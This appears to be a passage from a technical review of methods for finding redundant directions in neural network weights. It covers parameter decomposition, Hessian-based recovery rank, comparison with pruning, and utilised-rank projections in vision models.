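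The first of the two papers on weights, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), divides a network's weights into components. In its toy model of superposition, each component reads one input feature and writes it along one direction of a smaller hidden layer. There can be more of these directions than the hidden layer has dimensions. The paper argues that, in general, the direction a component writes into aligns with the gradient of the output with respect to the preactivations. That gradient has no part along an ignored direction, so a perfectly aligned component would not write into one. The approach could therefore leave out ignored directions without limiting the number of features.

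A dictionary for activations can keep splitting its features into finer ones as it grows, even when the layer only applies a linear map. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests whether weight components have the same problem. In a network with five features, two hidden dimensions and an added identity matrix that copies the hidden layer, the method found five components for the embedding and only two for the identity matrix, the fewest that can make up a two-dimensional identity.

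*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) also recovered five parts from a toy network of the same size, but less exactly, with a reconstruction error of 19% that the paper attributes to interference when several features are active together. Both tests used networks whose features were known in advance, so their success doesn't settle whether weight components would make a language model easier to interpret.

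### The behavioural recovery rank

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, count how many directions in weight space a trained network needs. They find the eigenvectors of the Hessian of the behavioural loss and order them from the most to the least curved. They then rebuild the weights from the first k directions:

θ̂ₖ = θ_ref + Πₖ(θ* − θ_ref).

Here θ* is the list of trained weights, θ_ref is a reference point, and Πₖ keeps only the part along the first k eigenvectors. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k for which the rebuilt network performs within a chosen tolerance. Finding this rank is a stronger test than counting small eigenvalues, because the researchers discard the other directions and run the network.

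In their main experiment, a "student" network learned to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" with ten inputs, ten hidden ReLU neurons and ten outputs. The students had from 3 to 20 hidden neurons, and the reference point was a network with all weights at zero. Each additional hidden neuron adds ten incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights, for a total of 21 parameters.

The recovery rank grew by 10.8 directions per added neuron while the student was narrower than the teacher, and by only 1.7 once it was at least as wide. The researchers had set the change of slope at the teacher's width of ten. When they instead estimated its position from the data, they got 9.5, with a 90% interval of 8.6 to 11.3. They found similar changes of slope when they varied the numbers of inputs and outputs or added noise to the training data.

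The recovery rank counts free directions whatever their cause, so we can't tell from it how many come from directions that later layers ignore. Suppose an extra student neuron exactly duplicates an existing one. Later layers then ignore one combination of the two preactivations, which frees 11 directions among the incoming weights and biases. The two activations are also equal, which frees ten directions among the outgoing weights and brings the total to 21, the number of new parameters. A neuron that is off on every input would also free 21 directions. The measured growth of 1.7 is close to the zero predicted in either case, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra neurons were duplicates, inactive or something else.

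Whether the recovery rank levels off as width increases also depends on the tolerance. When Matveev and colleagues required a mean squared error of at most 0.01, or 98% of the improvement over the reference network, the rank kept growing with width. Many directions with small curvature matter at that level of accuracy. Some students did not reach the target with any of the directions the researchers had kept, and excluding these students may make the reported rank too low.

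In networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the recovery rank did not level off even at looser tolerances. The researchers trained one network with two hidden layers at each of five widths, from 32 to 160 neurons per layer, and used the initial weights as the reference point. The recovery rank remained a small fraction of the parameter count but grew roughly in proportion to it.

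They describe this as consistent with a network whose capacity is still limited, meaning that extra width adds directions that affect its behaviour. But test accuracy barely changed, from 96.7% at width 64 to 96.9% at width 160, while the parameter count nearly tripled. The wider networks may instead have spread much the same ability over more directions. The accuracy targets also went no higher than 92%, which is close to what a linear classifier achieves, so the measurement is weak evidence about the directions needed for the last few percentage points.

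Unlike the interaction basis, the recovery rank depends on how the weights represent the function. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, as described earlier, leaves the output the same but changes the leading eigenvectors and can change the rank.

### Comparison with pruning

Matveev and colleagues compared the recovery rank with three ways of pruning the same networks without retraining. One removes the smallest weights, another removes whole neurons, and the third, Optimal Brain Damage, removes the weights that should have the least effect according to the diagonal of the Hessian. In the teacher-student experiment, the number of parameters each method had to keep continued to grow after the student became wider than the teacher.

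A free direction can involve many weights even when no single weight can be removed. In the two-neuron network, for example, raising one weight and lowering another can leave the output unchanged. Considering weights one at a time will miss such directions.

The size of the gap depends on how the directions are ordered. Curvature multiplied by the squared length of the trained weights along a direction better predicts the effect of deleting that direction. When the researchers ordered the directions by this product, the recovery rank in the teacher-student experiment fell by about half, and all three pruning methods then kept more parameters than the recovery rank at every width.

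But pruning without retraining also prevents the remaining weights from compensating for the removed ones. When Matveev and colleagues recalculated the best output weights after each removal, much of the gap disappeared. The number of parameters left after removing whole neurons no longer grew with student width. The two methods that remove individual weights still kept more parameters in wider students, and all three methods still kept more than the lower version of the recovery rank. So part of the original gap came from not adjusting the remaining weights, and only the rest can be due to free directions that mix many weights.

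A small recovery rank doesn't save memory either. Each eigenvector has one entry for every parameter, so for the widest MNIST network, which has 152,970 parameters, 1,000 eigenvectors contain about 153 million numbers. Matveev and colleagues leave open whether a basis could expose the same redundancy and still take little memory.

### Projecting weights onto the subspaces that the data use

Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, do obtain smaller networks, by working on one weight matrix at a time. They find the main directions of a layer's inputs and the main directions of its outputs, and replace W with

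W′ = P_T W P_S,

where P_S projects onto the input directions they keep and P_T onto the output directions. The utilised rank is the rank of W′. If it is r, they can replace an m × d matrix with two matrices of sizes m × r and r × d. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, this saves parameters when r is at most 614.

Garg and colleagues calculate the output directions from activations, using the layer's inputs and weights, and do not use the Jacobians of later layers. If they kept every output direction with non-zero variance, P_T would remove nothing beyond what P_S already removes, because the outputs W produces from its inputs would all vary within those directions.

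Later layers affect how many directions the researchers keep, because the researchers look for the smallest number that lowers validation accuracy by no more than a set amount, usually 0.1 percentage points per projection. But they always discard the directions with the least variance first. They would therefore keep a high-variance direction that later layers ignore, as can happen in PCA, and a low-variance direction that matters would stop the search early.

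The table shows results after fine-tuning the smaller networks. Utilisation is the rank divided by the largest possible rank, averaged over layers. The first four networks were trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Utilisation, original weights | Utilisation, projected weights | Parameters left | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 94% | 35% | 48% | 80.9% | 80.7% |
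| ViT-L/16 | 81% | 20% | 25% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 98% | 86% | 99% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 99% | 60% | 83% | 80.1% | 79.4% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 32% | 11% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 99% | 51% | 38% | 70.2% | 71.8% |

The savings are substantial in the larger networks, but they don't show that the original networks ignored the discarded directions. ViT-B/16 has about 50 linear layers with two projections each, so a tolerance of 0.1 points per projection allows accuracy to fall by about ten points in total. Fine-tuning for up to 300 passes through the training data then recovers the lost accuracy. The final accuracy therefore shows only that a smaller network can do the task.

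The utilised rank also depends heavily on the tolerance. For ViT-B/16, average utilisation was 58% when the tolerance was 0.01 points per projection and 22.5% when it was 0.5. Utilisation varies with the dataset too. VGG19 used a larger share of its dimensions on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

A method closer to the algebra of ignored directions would choose the output subspace from K, which measures how later layers respond. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a similar pruning method, EigenDamage (2019), which uses the Kronecker approximation to remove weights along directions of low curvature. That approach accounts for later layers from the start but is subject to the approximation's errors, so each removal still needs a test on the network itself.
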